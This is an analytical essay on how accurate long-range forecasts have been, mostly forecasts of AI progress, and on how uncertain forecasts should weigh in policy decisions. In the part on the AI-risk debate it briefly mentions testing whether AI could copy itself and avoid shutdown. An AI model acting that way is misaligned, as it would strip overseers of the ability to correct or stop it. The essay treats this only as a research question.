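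In *Futurist predictions*, the programmer Dan Luu reached a much harsher verdict using a different sample, drawn from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists. He rated the physicist Michio Kaku's predictions 3% accurate. He found the predictions of John Naisbitt, who studied newspapers for signs of social trends, too vague to score but right about much of the larger picture. After examining the futurists' methods, Luu blamed some of the worst results on the habit of treating one technology, such as computers or biotechnology, as the answer to everything. According to the summary *Dan Luu futurist prediction methods and accuracy*, he regards the poor record as evidence against current attempts to help humanity by predicting its problems decades ahead.

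One reader who examined Luu's criticism of Karnofsky, in *Dan Luu on futurist predictions*, would have judged the track records quite differently. The samples of novelists and futurists were always likely to give different results. Novelists may stay famous partly because their books have not dated badly, whereas futurists can become famous for bold claims long before anyone can check them. Neither group had to give probabilities, and both had reason to be entertaining. Their records are reasonable evidence against the views that all long-range prediction is absurd and that a clever, imaginative person can be trusted to do it, but they are very weak evidence about a careful forecaster who states her uncertainty.

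### What each side may claim

Meliorists can fairly claim that judgement has beaten a demanding baseline on two subjects at both 10 and 25 years, though only narrowly on borders at 25. That is enough to reject the idea that all long-range judgement is guesswork. It does not refute the feasibility claim, because that claim is about technology, and no study of technology forecasts has both the stated probabilities and the credible baselines needed to refute it.

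Strong skeptics can reasonably demand better evidence before they trust a particular long-range judgement about a new technology, especially when no trend supports it. They go too far if they say the record proves such judgement worthless, because a hit rate without a baseline can't show whether forecasters have skill. Weak skeptics have some support for preferring trends to opinions, but for the same reason they have much less support for claims about how good expert opinion is on its own.

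Tetlock and colleagues propose that the two sides make bets before the next study. For example, skeptics might predict that beyond five years, specialists' advantage over non-specialists will have an effect size of zero, with a standard deviation of 0.1. (An effect size is the average difference divided by how much the differences vary.) Meliorists might predict 0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.15. The effect on nuclear weapons questions was 0.4, four standard deviations from the skeptics' prediction and 1.3 from the meliorists'. On border questions it was 0.08 in favour of the non-specialists, 0.8 standard deviations from the skeptics' prediction and almost 1.9 from the meliorists'. These results don't settle the bet, because neither side had agreed to the terms in advance and the questions favoured the forecasters.

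A similar bet about technology would need some changes. Each side should choose half of the questions, so that neither can fill the test with easy or impossible ones. The forecasters should state probabilities, and they should have to beat both a panel of educated amateurs and a simple extrapolation of trends, since specialists can outdo the amateurs and still do no better than the extrapolation. If researchers started such a test now, its first ten-year results would arrive in 2036.

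## How forecasts about AI have turned out

People have predicted human-level AI since the 1950s, and in recent years some have stated probabilities and checked the results. A fair test of the record has to count forecasts of slow progress as well as fast, because both can be wrong. Boden, for example, predicted that nobody would build human-level AI within a century.

### Early predictions

Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, found 257 predictions about AI made between 1950 and 2012, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) judged these dates to be little better than random guesses. Excluding dates after 2100, the experts' predictions had a standard deviation of 26 years and the non-experts'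 27. More than a third of the dated predictions put human-level AI 15 to 25 years after they were made, and the ones that had already failed followed the same pattern.

The predicted dates for human-level AI differ so much that most of them must be wrong, whenever it arrives. But some were still in the future in 2014, so Armstrong and colleagues mostly measured disagreement rather than accuracy. Their firmest finding is that experts agreed with each other no more than outsiders did. They had reason to expect this, because people develop good judgement mainly when they find out quickly whether they were right, and nobody who predicts AI decades ahead can find out quickly.

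It was also hard to know which forecasters to trust. In 1955 four leading researchers proposed a summer workshop at Dartmouth College, where they thought ten people could make a significant advance in two months on problems such as getting machines to use language. Ten years later the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who had no background in AI, compared the field to alchemy and predicted that progress would be slow, with early successes giving way to unexpected difficulties. Dreyfus was right, and his forecast still looked good in 2014, but Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the Dartmouth group should have seemed much more reliable by all reasonable measures.

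### Surveys of AI researchers

A collection of published predictions over-represents people who like to publish them. Surveys partly avoid this by asking a whole group the same questions. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a survey from 2012 and 2013 in which the median expert gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by about 2040 to 2050, and a 90% chance by 2075.

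Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed researchers who had published at leading AI venues. They had 738 participants in 2022 and 2,778 in October 2023, and repeated many questions from a survey in 2016. One question asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Another asked when machines would be able to do this for every occupation. The combined answers gave a 50% chance by these years:

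| Survey | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

The forecast date for AI being able to do every task barely changed over six years, then moved 13 years earlier in about fourteen months, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT. Over the same two periods, the forecast date for every occupation moved 28 years later and then 48 years earlier.

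In 2023, the forecast dates for machines doing every task and every job were 69 years apart, even though a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. A subtler change of wording also had a large effect. When participants named the year by which they saw a 50% chance of machines doing every task, their answers put it 17 years away, compared with 34 years when others gave probabilities for fixed years.

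The date depends too heavily on how the question is worded to be a sound basis for planning. The surveys are better evidence of a change in opinion, because each round used much the same wordings. In 2023, even the wording that drew longer estimates gave a shorter wait than the combined answer in 2022. But opinion hasn't always moved in that direction. For 15 of 18 narrower tasks included in the 2016 survey, researchers have since given later dates than they did then.

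Many people invited to such surveys don't answer. About a fifth of the researchers invited (524 of 2,652) took part in a similar 2019 survey that Grace and colleagues cite. Grace and colleagues found that most groups responded to their own survey at similar rates. That is reassuring, but people with strong views may still have been more likely to answer. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) also raises the concern that surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about what their field can achieve.

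Forecasts from formal models differ even more than researchers' forecasts do. Grace and colleagues list five models whose median dates for human-level or transformative AI are 2052, 2064, after 2100 (for two of them) and after 3000. Unlike the simple models that predicted energy costs better than experts did, models of when AGI will arrive have no long record to extend, so each depends on somebody's judgement about what to measure instead.

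In spring 2026 the experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a median date of 2050 for AGI, if it arrives this century, and the superforecasters gave 2047. The panel's definition of AGI leaves out physical work, so it should be easier to meet than the one in Grace and colleagues' survey, yet the panel's experts gave a date three years later than that survey's respondents did. The experts and the respondents answered different questions, and the panel's date also depends on when most of its members would agree that AGI exists.

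The panel is more useful for tracking how the same people change their minds. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, experts raised their average forecast of AI's impact by 2040 from 7.86 to 8.06, on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade and 8 is a technology of the century. Superforecasters raised theirs by about twice as much, from 7.50 to 7.89.

The institute has also had trouble wording the panel's results. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025) objected that the institute had presented some answers as the probabilities of slow or rapid progress by 2030. The institute had instead asked experts what share of the panel would say that each scenario best matched events. An expert who is certain that 23% of the panel will choose rapid progress gives the same answer as one who sees a 23% chance that everyone will. According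 to a comment on *Introducing LEAP* (2025), the institute then corrected its report.

### Unsolved mathematics problems

Grace and colleagues also asked when AI would be able to solve a long-standing mathematics problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, each of which had a million-dollar prize offered for it in 2000. This was one of only six tasks, out of 39, that the surveyed researchers thought AI would not have a 50% chance of doing until after 2033, more than ten years away. In September 2026, less than three years after the survey, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. In November, mathematicians had a proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis, and AI had helped to find that proof.

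The institute's panel did better on this question in 2025. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), experts gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. A quarter of them put the chance at 81% or more, and another quarter put it at 30% or less. A forecast of 60% gets a Brier score of 0.16, while 81% gets 0.04 and 30% gets 0.49.

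The timing was surprising even given the 60% forecast. A 60% chance by the end of 2040 is about 6% a year if the chance is the same every year, and AI took little more than one year. The Brier score doesn't measure this, because a forecast "by 2040" gets the same score whether the event happens in 2026 or 2039.

In 2014, Armstrong and colleagues used the Riemann hypothesis to explain why AI might be hard to forecast. They contrasted goals reachable through "grind", meaning hard work and money, with goals that require new ideas. Moore's law was their example of grind. They asked how anyone would predict when somebody would prove the Riemann hypothesis. They thought that if building AI was as hard as that, predicted dates would be far less reliable.

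The surveys support the skeptics' claim that it is hard to predict when new ideas will arrive. But if machines can supply the ideas, a company can get more of them by buying more computing power, and solving a famous problem then depends partly on the amount of work put in. Researchers in 2023 could have foreseen this only by forecasting how good AI would get at mathematics, which they underestimated.

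### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people, some superforecasters and some specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, biology or catastrophic risk generally. From June to October they forecast threats to humanity over periods from a couple of years to the rest of the century, with incentives to share persuasive arguments. The organisers wanted to know whether people who disagreed could change each other's minds, and whether the more accurate forecasters held different views about the distant future from the rest.

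The participants changed their minds very little. Grace and colleagues report that the median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The 95% interval around the median was 0.49% to 10% for the experts and 0.10% to 0.75% for the superforecasters, so the two intervals overlapped slightly.

Wording can change estimates of such small probabilities enormously. *A major flaw* describes a 2023 survey by the institute in which people who answered in percentages gave a median of 5% for human extinction by 2100. When people answered in the form "1 in X", with examples such as the chance of a lightning strike, the median was about 750,000 times lower. AI researchers' estimates seem steadier. Grace and colleagues asked them about extinction in three ways and got medians of 5% or 10%, but all three questions asked for percentages.

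By 2025 the institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had underestimated AI, superforecasters more so. These are the probabilities they had given to the results that AI achieved:

| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
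| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The same forecasters overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median expert had expected $3.50 and the median superforecaster $4.50. Machines captured about 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while the median expert had expected 0.60 million and the median superforecaster 0.32 million. Someone who concluded from the AI questions that forecasters always underestimate technology, and adjusted these forecasts to match, would have made them less accurate.

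Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts. There was weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but none that it beat the trend rule. The rules had an advantage because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or things that change slowly.

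People's accuracy on these questions was almost uncorrelated with their views on long-term risks, though with so few questions, many of them about related events, the analysis could have missed a modest correlation. At present, nobody can use the results to choose between the experts' 3% estimate of extinction and the superforecasters' 0.38%. Superforecasters made larger errors on AI, but this favors the experts' estimate only if skill at forecasting exam scores carries over to forecasting catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor doubted that it does, and the tournament gives no reason to believe it.

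A 2023 follow-up, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, suggests why short-run results didn't help. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were much less worried, and had them argue for eight weeks. The median estimated chance of an existential catastrophe (extinction or a permanent collapse) from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20% in the worried group and rose from 0.10% to 0.12% in the other.

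Both groups gave about a 90% chance that AI will outperform people at more than 95% of economically important mental work by 2100, but they disagreed about what would follow. The worried group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the less worried group's was 2450. The less worried group tended to assume that the world changes slowly and to distrust theoretical arguments with many steps.

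Rosenberg and colleagues also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and bring the groups closer together. One of the best was whether independent testers would find that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown, but the researchers expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap. Many capability results and AI's near-term economic effects looked even less likely to change anyone's mind about catastrophe.

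### Benchmarks and the length of tasks

Forecasters who follow AI closely have predicted benchmark results better, at least over a single year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored the predictions of 421 people, most of them early in careers related to AI. Half of them expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030.

| Benchmark | Score when the survey began | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
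|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research problems; 1 is an expert's solution) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

Two of the five forecasts were almost exactly right, one was too high and two were too low. These forecasters had some help, because OpenAI announced a much better model around the time of the survey, raising the top FrontierMath score to 24%. As in the tournament, short-run accuracy had little relation to long-run views. People who expected human-level machines by 2030 did about as well as those who expected them later.

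Benchmark scores stop being informative when they approach 100%. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, times skilled people on software tasks and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. This measure, called the model's 50% time horizon, has no upper limit. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put its historical doubling time at about 210 days, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. He had earlier thought there were reasonable arguments that 2025 would be faster still and that the time horizon might reach 8 hours by August, but progress was slower than that.

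The following year, a forecast based on the trend proved too cautious. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) explains that the longest time horizon in January 2026 was about five hours. Doubling every 210 days would make that about 17 hours after a year, and doubling every 135 days about 33 hours. Cotra's median forecast for the end of 2026 was 24 hours. The next leading model came out only two and a half months after the previous one, and its estimated time horizon was about 12 hours, compared with the 6 or 7 hours expected from those doubling times.

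But the 95% interval around the 12-hour estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. That range is consistent with the old trend, the faster one or an even faster one, so forecasters could no longer tell from this measure how wrong they had been.

The institute's panel made a similar forecast with a stricter standard, success 80% of the time. When the survey opened in April 2026, the longest time horizon at that standard was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, almost exactly what doubling every 210 days would give. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

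Extending a trend still takes judgement about which part of it to extend. Over ten years, doubling every 135 days gives a time horizon about 800 times as long as doubling every 210 days. The forecast dates differ much less, as they did for other technologies. Starting from five hours, the time horizon would reach a working month in just under two years at the faster rate and just under three at the slower.

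METR extended its tests in November 2026 with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Some abilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. The update added much longer tasks and some that require judgement, and models did worse on the tasks requiring judgement. Models designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers, who considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

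The best objection to forecasting AGI from the length of tasks is that developers can train models intensively on tasks a computer can mark, such as mathematics and programming, so progress there may be a poor guide to progress elsewhere. Sayash Kapoor said he wasn't surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks. But these results are from late 2026 and don't establish how fast judgement is improving. Forecasters would need several years of the same tests to measure that.

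### *AI 2027* and the speed of AI research

The AI Futures Project published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. In the story, companies use AI to automate AI research, progress speeds up sharply, and superintelligence arrives by the end of 2027. Although the scenario is very specific, its dates were not every author's best guess. Epoch AI notes that one author, Eli Lifland, at one point had a median AGI date of around 2031.

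The group's later forecasts imply that the scenario was too fast. By mid-2026, the group expected superintelligence in 2030 unless governments intervened. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that the group's expected dates had recently become slightly earlier and that it had improved its model. The original version of the model used METR's time horizons to predict when AI would write code so well that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

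The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, judges the scenario more favourably and thinks the speed of AI research is several months ahead of what it predicted. He relies on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimates that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The scenario can predict superintelligence too early and still underestimate the speed of research, so calling it "on track" means little unless graders say which measure they are using.

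METR's researchers spent eleven weeks at Anthropic interviewing staff and examining internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on an index combining many benchmarks were rising at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of doing the analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up.

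This bears on the dispute over whether ideas are getting harder to find. A doubled rate of progress, due mostly to AI, suggests that at Anthropic in 2026 better AI sped up research more than the growing difficulty of finding ideas slowed it. But this result covers only one company over one year, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how much of the speed-up was due to AI.

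Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence. Extrapolations are much more sensitive to small errors when the growth rate is rising than when it is constant, and any bottleneck that has yet to appear in the data would push the date back.

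Even people who expect AI to transform the world underestimated how much AI research would speed up. Mowshowitz writes that METR's team did not expect substantial acceleration, and that Greenblatt expected AI research to go only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast in 2026.

### Which forecasts could have failed by now

Many of the large misses since 2022 were forecasts of slow progress, but counting misses can mislead. Suppose one person predicted in 2023 that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2034, and another predicted that it wouldn't. The second person could be proved wrong as soon as AI solved one, but couldn't be proved right before 2034. Until their deadlines pass, long-range forecasts like these can only be settled in favor of the person who predicted fast progress.

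Forecasts of fast progress with near deadlines can be proven wrong sooner, and some prominent ones have been. By September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five predictions and counted four as misses. Geoffrey Hinton predicted that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021, Dario Amodei that it would write 90% of code by 2025, Elon Musk that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman that AI agents would join the workforce that year. The fifth prediction, that AI would win a gold medal at the mathematical olympiad by 2025, came true, though superforecasters had thought it very unlikely. These five were chosen for being high-profile, so they don't show how accurate forecasters are in general, but they do show that forecasts have both overestimated and underestimated AI progress.

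Forecasts of AI's own forecasting skill show how a prediction of slow progress can look doubtful well before its target date. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* recalls that the statistician Nate Silver said AI would take 10 to 15 years to match the best human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen said one or two. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, notes that in July 2026 the institute announced that AI had probably matched skilled humans on its benchmark. He had written a year earlier that the best language models couldn't compete.

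Whether Silver has already lost depends on who counts as "the best". *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson 2026) compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI forecasters. The professionals were ahead, but by a margin far too small to be statistically significant. Individually, though, four of the ten professionals beat every AI.

Comparisons are fairest when everybody answers the same questions and the questions close on fixed dates. On such questions, forecasters in the tournament clearly tended to expect slower AI progress than occurred. Participants in Epoch AI's survey mostly expected rapid progress, and their benchmark forecasts had no consistent bias. This is encouraging for weak skeptics, because people can try to correct a bias they can measure. But a correction learned from one period may fail in the next, and the researchers who pushed back their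 predicted dates for most tasks after 2016 had presumably been too optimistic about some of them.

These results don't directly test the feasibility claim, which is about horizons of ten years or more. The tournament's scored questions covered at most about three years, and Epoch AI's covered one year. The forecasts people most want to check, about when AGI will arrive and what it will do, are still unresolved. Skeptics can reasonably argue that anyone who misjudged the next three years so badly deserves little trust about the next thirty. But that argument applies equally to people who are confident that not much will happen.

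### Capabilities and social effects

In Epoch AI's survey, forecasts of AI's effects on the world were less accurate than forecasts of its test scores. The median forecaster expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion at the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey had given participants an outdated starting figure, but Epoch AI calculated that even from the correct figure, growth at the top of the range many participants expected would have produced only about $19 billion. Participants overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name computers or technological advances as the country's most important problem, when about 0.6% did.

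Forecasters who were roughly right about what AI could do underestimated how much people would pay for it and overestimated how much people would worry about it. Epoch AI suggests this is partly because forecasters lacked good data on real-world effects to extrapolate from. Three of the four misses in AI Forecast Ledger's tally, on radiologists, programmers and the workforce, were also about what people would do with AI. Hospitals can keep employing radiologists after AI has learned to read scans, because radiologists do other work too and someone has to take responsibility for the result.

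Epoch AI quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who observed that models are becoming more impressive at the rate predicted by people who expect AGI soon, but more useful only at the rate predicted by people who expect it late. Epoch AI thinks the survey mostly supports this, with the obvious exception of revenue, which grew nearly fivefold in 2025.

Acemoglu's forecast is about social effects too. He estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital, by at most 0.66% over ten years, or less than 0.07% a year. Productivity growth normally varies by many times that amount each year, so nobody could detect such an effect in the national statistics. The figures before 2034 can refute the forecast only if AI's effect is far larger than he expected.

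His inputs, which came from studies of earlier AI, are easier to question. If AI affected twice as many tasks and saved twice as much on each, the gain would be about 2.6%, which is four times his figure but still not revolutionary. Progress on software and mathematics since 2024 makes it plausible that AI will affect a larger share of tasks, but it is much weaker evidence about savings across the whole economy, where much of the work is physical or hard to check.

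AI companies' revenue doesn't settle the matter either, because a firm that pays a million dollars for AI and saves a million dollars on wages has gained nothing. A better test would compare the output of similar firms that adopted AI at different times, and also count what they spent on AI and on reorganising their work.

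## Whether less reliable predictions should get less weight in decisions

A strong skeptic doesn't have to win the argument about accuracy. She can accept that some long-range forecasts beat guessing and still hold the priority claim, that nearer predictions should get more attention. The usual argument for it goes like this:

1. Predictions about the distant future are less reliable than predictions about the near future.
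2. Governments have limited money, staff and political time.
3. They should spend these where predictions are most reliable.
4. So they should attend to nearer predictions first.

Step 1 is true as a generalisation. Errors in cost forecasts grow with the horizon, and so did errors in forecasts about borders and nuclear weapons. But the horizon is a poor guide when comparing forecasts on different subjects. In the study by Tetlock and colleagues, specialists' forecasts about nuclear weapons 25 years ahead improved on the base rate more than forecasts about borders five years ahead did, so a minister who trusted whichever forecast had the shorter horizon would have chosen the worse one.

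Step 2 is also true, though different measures use different resources. Building a laboratory takes money and engineers, while requiring companies to report accidents mostly takes a few weeks of a legislature's time.

The argument fails at step 3 because it considers only how reliable a prediction is. Astronomers can predict sunrise to the minute, but governments don't need a policy for it. A prediction deserves attention when that attention can change what happens by enough to justify the effort. That depends on how large the loss would be, whether anyone can prevent it, and how early they would have to start. Reliability also matters, because officials who act on bad forecasts waste money.

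### How likely a danger has to be

Suppose a measure costs 1 and would prevent a loss of 50. If the loss has probability p, the measure saves 50p on average, so it pays if

50p > 1, or p > 2%

For p, we can borrow the median estimates of extinction from AI in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 3% for the AI experts and 0.38% for the superforecasters. The average gain from the measure, after subtracting its cost, is then:

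| Loss prevented | Probability needed | Gain at 3% | Gain at 0.38% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5% | −0.4 | −0.9 |
| 50 | 2% | 0.5 | −0.8 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 29 | 2.8 |

The disagreement between the experts and the superforecasters affects the decision only when the loss is between about 33 and 263 times the cost of the measure. If the loss is 50 times the cost, the measure is worth taking on the experts' estimate but not on the superforecasters'. If it is 1,000 times the cost, the measure is worth taking on either estimate, even though the two differ by a factor of eight. If it is 20 times the cost, the measure isn't worth taking on either.

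We can also work out what a better forecast would be worth. Suppose an official thinks the experts and the superforecasters are equally likely to be right. Her own probability is then the average, 1.69%, and she does nothing if the potential loss is 50. If researchers could tell her which group was right, she would act half the time and gain 0.5 when she did. The research is therefore worth up to 0.25, a quarter of the cost of the measure. If the potential loss is 1,000, the research is worth nothing, because she would act whichever group was right. Depending on the stakes, an unreliable forecast may be a good reason to pay for research or to do nothing, or it may be no obstacle to acting.

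The example simplifies real decisions by assuming that the measure works perfectly and that a future loss counts as much as a present one. If the measure removed only a tenth of the risk, the probability needed to justify it with a loss of 1,000 would rise from 0.1% to 1%, which is again between the superforecasters' and experts' estimates. If the official discounted the future at 3% a year, a loss 25 years away would count for less than half as much, and the probability needed with a loss of 50 would rise from 2% to about 4%, above even the experts' estimate.

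It also assumes that the measure does no harm, that the official knows its cost, and that she cares only about averages. And it treats each group as if all its members agreed. According to *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, by Narayanan and Kapoor, a quarter of the tournament's AI experts gave 12% or more and a quarter gave 0.25% or less. The lowest quarter of superforecasters gave figures too close to zero to see on the chart, so some of them should reject the measure even with a loss of 1,000.

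### How much to discount a doubtful forecast

People often talk as if giving a forecast less weight meant treating the danger as smaller. It means moving from the forecast towards whatever one would have believed without it. If the official gives a forecast a weight of w, she should use roughly

probability = w × forecast + (1 − w) × prior belief

Suppose the official would have said 1% on her own, a forecaster says 10%, and she gives the forecast a weight of one-fifth. Her estimate becomes 2.8%, which is still enough to justify the measure if the loss is 50. If the forecaster instead says 0.1%, the same weight gives her an estimate of 0.82%, so she is more worried than she would be if she fully trusted the forecast.

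A skeptic can fairly ask where the 1% came from. For a danger with no good reference class, the official's prior belief may be no better founded than the forecast, and the formula can't improve it. But the skeptic has the same problem, because ignoring the danger amounts to using a prior belief close to zero.

Philosophers have a more ambitious version of this problem. Longtermism is the view that the effects of our actions on the very distant future matter enormously, perhaps more than anything else about them. An obvious objection is that we can't foresee those effects. *When Decay Meets Stakes*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats this as a race between two rates. Suppose that forecasting skill shrinks by a proportion k each year of the horizon, while the stakes grow by a proportion g. The value of acting on a forecast h years ahead is then proportional to

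e^(−kh) × e^(gh) = e^((g − k)h)

If the stakes grow faster than forecasting skill fades, acting on a forecast is worth more the longer its horizon. When the stakes grow at 3% a year (g) and skill fades at 2% a year (k), acting on a forecast 100 years ahead is worth 2.7 times as much as acting on one about today. If k is 5% instead, it is worth about a seventh as much.

Longer horizons can still have more value when the stakes grow more slowly. If the stakes are proportional to the horizon and k is 5%, the value under the essay's formula peaks at 20 years, where it is about four times the value at two years. If the stakes grow with the square of the horizon, the peak is at 40 years.

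Nobody has measured k for forecasts of AI over decades, but the study of nuclear weapons and borders gives a rough idea of its size. Skill, measured as the share of the base-rate forecast's error that people removed, fell from two-thirds at 10 years to a half at 25 years for nuclear weapons, and from a third to an eighth for borders. This implies a k of about 2% a year for nuclear weapons and 6.5% for borders. Each figure comes from only two points and a handful of events, but they suggest that k varies a lot between subjects, so no general rule about horizons will be right for all of them. According to the essay, David Rhys Bernard and Eva Vivalt reviewed the prospects for forecasting the far future and reached the related conclusion that near-term forecasting can be informative, but the skill is fragile when people carry it into a new domain.

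The model multiplies the value of acting by forecasting skill, so acting has no value when skill is zero. This is a flaw, because even if the forecaster has no skill, the official still has her prior belief, which may be enough to justify acting. The model also assumes that skill is unrelated to the stakes. The essay concedes that the model will overstate the value of distant bets if the most important outcomes are also the hardest to forecast. That seems likely for AI, because forecasters can practise predicting test scores but not catastrophes.

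One reader of the essay worried about long chains of reasoning. If a plan depends on five steps, each with an 80% chance of being right, it has a 33% chance of working (0.8⁵). The author replied that the steps often share causes, so if one is right the others probably are too, and multiplying exaggerates the doubt. Either way, a 33% chance of working would justify the plan if it could prevent a large enough loss. The objection is stronger when the steps are much less certain than 80%, as they often are in arguments about AI decades ahead.

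### Starting early enough

A safeguard that takes ten years to build can't protect against a danger five years away. Anyone who wants it in place by 2036 has to decide in 2026, using whatever ten-year forecast is available. A two-year forecast can't guide that decision, however reliable it is, because the safeguard won't be finished within two years.

Skeptics can answer that she should wait until the danger is clearer. Waiting has real advantages, since most feared dangers never arrive and she saves the cost of preparing for them. But it works only if the warning comes early enough. Take the measure that costs 1 again, and suppose that the danger has a 3% chance of being real. If the official waits, she will eventually find out whether it is. If it is real, she starts work at once, and r is the chance that she finishes in time. Her average gains, with a loss of L, are:

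- acting now: 0.03 × L − 1
- waiting: 0.03 × (r × L − 1)

Waiting is better if r is above about 35% for a loss of 50, or about 97% for a loss of 1,000. The second threshold drops to about 74% if she accepts the superforecasters' 0.38% instead. So waiting can be reasonable when the stakes are moderate, even if the warning will probably come too late, but when the stakes are very high, she needs to be confident that it will come in time.

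That confidence is itself a long-term prediction, because to estimate r the official has to forecast how quickly the danger would develop and how long the safeguard would take. Someone who says "we'll deal with it when it comes" has made an optimistic forecast of both, usually without noticing.

David Collingridge, who studied how societies control technology, described the difficulty in a 1980 book. Edge's *The Collingridge Dilemma* quotes his best-known summary: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". His example was the motor car. Croy (1996) explains in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* that people in 1908 could easily have changed how cars were designed and used, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution or the problems with lead in petrol. Today everyone knows the problems, but changing the system is slow and expensive.

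Control gets harder for two reasons. Technologies come to depend on each other, so replacing petrol cars also means replacing filling stations and retraining mechanics. As *Social Control of Technological Risks* points out, groups that benefit from a technology also grow up around it and resist changes to it.

Collingridge, following Popper, agreed with strong skeptics that attempts to foresee the effects of a new technology were doomed. But he wanted governments to choose technologies whose mistakes people could discover quickly and correct cheaply, a property he called corrigibility, rather than concentrate on the near term. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, list related advice, such as keeping several technical options open and preventing any one of them from becoming too entrenched. Many small power stations, for example, leave more room to change course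 than a few enormous ones. Collingridge's position is therefore close to that of the emergency planner who thinks long-term forecasting is hopeless but still wants precautions.

Croy objects that following this advice requires the predictions Collingridge ruled out. Corrigible options usually cost more, and someone has to decide how much extra to pay. In 1908 nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring air pollution, because nobody foresaw the pollution. Croy argues that if we know nothing about what will go wrong, we have no reason to prefer one path to another and might as well choose at random. If the mistakes turn out to be trivial, the extra money will have been wasted.

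Croy is right about the price of flexibility, but goes too far in saying that total ignorance supports a random choice. An official can often tell which of two decisions will be easier to reverse without knowing why anyone might want to reverse it. For example, a five-year licence is easier to withdraw than a permanent one, so if the two cost about the same, the five-year licence is better even if the official has no idea what the problems will be. When the flexible option costs much more, the official needs some idea of how likely and how serious mistakes are. Croy's own proposal, that developers should always include some corrigible options among those they pursue, requires less foresight than making every technology corrigible.

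Complete ignorance is also rare. As Croy notes, people in 1990 could foresee the consequences of the electric car far better than anyone in 1908 could foresee those of the petrol car, because they had 80 years of experience with cars.

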